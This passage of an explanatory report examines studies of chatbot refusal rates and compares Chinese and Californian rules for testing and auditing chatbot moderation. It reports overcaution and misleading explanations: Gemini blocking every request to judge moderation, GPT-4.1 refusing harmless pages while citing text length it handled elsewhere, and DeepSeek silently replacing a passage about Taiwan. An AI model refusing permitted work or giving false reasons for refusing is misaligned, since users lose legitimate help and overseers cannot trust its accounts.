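The paper's summary gives much lower figures, where GPT-4o judged 18% of web answers to be moderated, compared with 9% of Gemini's API answers and 13% of ChatGPT's. These are actually the percentages of pairs in which GPT-4o judged one answer more moderated than the other. Even as comparisons, they are weak evidence. For Gemini, GPT-4o judged the web answer stricter in 18 pairs and the API answer stricter in 9. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in eight. The human judges split 6 to 4. Only Claude's judgements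 show a gap too large to attribute to chance, and Claude agreed poorly with the humans, with a kappa on ChatGPT's answers of 0.04, barely better than guessing.

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the web versions are consistently stricter than the API. That is plausible for ChatGPT, where all four judges' ratings point in that direction, but the size of the gap is unknown. For Gemini, even the direction is doubtful. The web and API tests also differed in ways unrelated to filtering. The researchers sent their standing instruction as a system prompt through the API but pasted it into the message on the web. ChatGPT's web answers were about twice as long as its API answers, while Gemini's were shorter on the web. The researchers sent each statement only once through each and included no harmless statements for comparison.

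The study's practical lessons hold even if its main result doesn't. The operator should test the app as users open it, and arrange this with its own engineers in advance, because the researchers couldn't automate the web tests and had to enter the statements by hand. It should also have people label a few hundred randomly chosen answers to measure the judge's errors before relying on its totals. Finally, it should check that the judge doesn't block the requests. The researchers also wanted to use Gemini as a judge, but it blocked every request to assess moderation, citing safety.

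### Keep testing after launch

A test shows only how the product behaved on the day of the test. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes *AI Watchman*, a monitoring system that ran through the summer of 2025 and measured how quickly refusals can change. The researchers collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics and translated them into Chinese. Every two weeks they asked GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and, after its release in August, GPT-5 to repeat the pages. Once a week they also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter offered to developers.

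| System | Share of pages refused or flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 2.7% |
| DeepSeek, English | 2.5% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 2.4% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% |

Despite these low averages, refusal rates differed widely between topics. DeepSeek refused about 31% of the pages on sensitive Chinese subjects, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. Refusal rates also changed without any announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint did not show this rise. In the week of 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages about abortion rose from zero to 20%.

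That second jump came from two pages, so Dai and colleagues checked whether it was due to chance by repeating some of the requests 100 times each with GPT-4.1, whose abortion refusals had also risen. The model never refused a control page about skilled workers and always refused one on the history of abortion. It refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had not refused that page in any earlier round. A single run can easily miss a refusal that happens most of the time. Across the five systems, the share of pages that a system sometimes refused and sometimes repeated ranged from 0.1% for DeepSeek in Chinese to 5.6% for GPT-4.1.

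The researchers suggest that the changes may reflect the war in Gaza and a Texas bill on abortion medication, but the only evidence is the timing. Not every refusal in the table is a judgement about content. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, even after the researchers had shortened the pages and tried again. That explanation is also doubtful, because the model repeated many longer pages.

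The count also misses some restrictions. The researchers found refusals by searching for phrases such as "beyond my current scope", so they didn't count cases where DeepSeek replaced a passage about Taiwan with the Chinese government's position. They could not monitor ChatGPT itself automatically, so they estimated its behaviour by combining the model's refusals with the endpoint's flags, which leaves out anything else the product adds.

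The operator of the example app controls the model's weights, so the model won't change without the operator's knowledge, but the rest of the product will. The Chinese standard calls for weekly updates to the keyword list, and a rented guard model or search service can change at any time. The standard requires a new assessment only after "important" updates to the *model*, so a badly chosen keyword could block thousands of harmless questions for months without triggering a formal retest. Assessors check that a record exists for each important update, though Bit Wise notes that the 2024 draft gave little guidance on what counts as important.

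The operator can catch this with less work by running a fixed set of perhaps 300 permitted and 300 forbidden questions through the app after every change. If wrong refusals rise from 9 to 15, the increase could be chance, so the operator takes each question whose result changed and runs it about 20 times. Repeating questions also suits output filters, which block inconsistently, as the tests of five Chinese services showed.

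### What other regimes accept as evidence

California requires descriptions and counts rather than a minimum test score. Besides the published self-harm protocol, SB 243 requires annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The reports may not identify users, and the office will post data from them on its website, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023* (2026). The number of crisis referrals will be hard to interpret because it rises if the filter improves, if it flags more harmless messages, or if the app gains users.

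Governor Newsom signed a newer Californian law, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. It repeals SB 243's extra duties towards known minors, including the three-hourly reminder, and replaces them with a longer list (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). Most of the new duties start on 1 July 2027. Operators must either determine every user's age or give all users the children's protections.

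From that date, an operator that admits children must assess the risks to them before it releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. The law ties these assessments to releases, although Xinhua describes them as annual. The text of the law, published by CalMatters (2026), requires a summary of the results for each type of harm and a description of the methods. An operator that used only public benchmarks must justify running no other tests. This rule is useful because developers can tune a model to a public benchmark, just as they can to their own question bank.

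Independent auditors then check the operator's compliance. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, or before launch for a chatbot released later, and audits follow every two years. A substantial modification requires an earlier audit if the risk assessment shows that the change increases the danger to children. The auditor must describe the safeguards and the tests of how well they work, and the lead auditor signs the results under penalty of perjury. The operator sends a summary to the attorney general and publishes a shorter one.

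| | Chinese standard | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Test scores, documents and interviews | Published protocol and annual counts | Risk assessment and audit report |
| Who produces it | The provider, or an agency it chooses | The operator | The operator and an independent auditor |
| Numerical pass mark | Yes | No | No |
| Test of the finished product | Only for intellectual property, plus regulators' own tests | Not specified | Left to the operator, with the auditor reviewing the records |

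The Chinese approach gives the operator a clear target, but the operator may do only enough to meet it. Adam's Law lets the operator choose tests that suit its product, but two operators with very different error rates could both produce an acceptable report. The law gives auditors access to documents but doesn't expressly require them to try the chatbot. It does require operators to test, by January 2028, whether representative groups of children and parents can find and use the safety features.

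The EU's ban on undressing tools and Britain's proposed duties for chatbots don't set a required test score either, but product tests are the obvious way for an EU provider to show that its safeguards are adequate.

### Records worth keeping

Under Adam's Law, an operator must keep the documents its auditor needs for as long as the chatbot is in use, plus five years. It must also keep conversations that indicate a child's serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years in the cases the law specifies. China's limits on keeping identifying messages pull the other way. The operator can reduce the conflict by storing test records, which need no real users' messages, separately from conversations. For the example app, these records would include:

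- **Versions:** the model, system prompt, filters, keyword list and content standard in use on each date.
- **Thresholds:** the setting for each category, the action it triggers and the sample used to choose it.
- **Test sets:** every question, who wrote it and whether anyone has used it for training.
- **Test runs:** the raw answers, the interface, the number of repeats, and the judge with its own error rate.
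- **Error rates:** missed violations and over-blocking for each risk and language, with the number of questions behind each figure.
- **Changes:** what changed, who approved it, the reason and the result of the retest.
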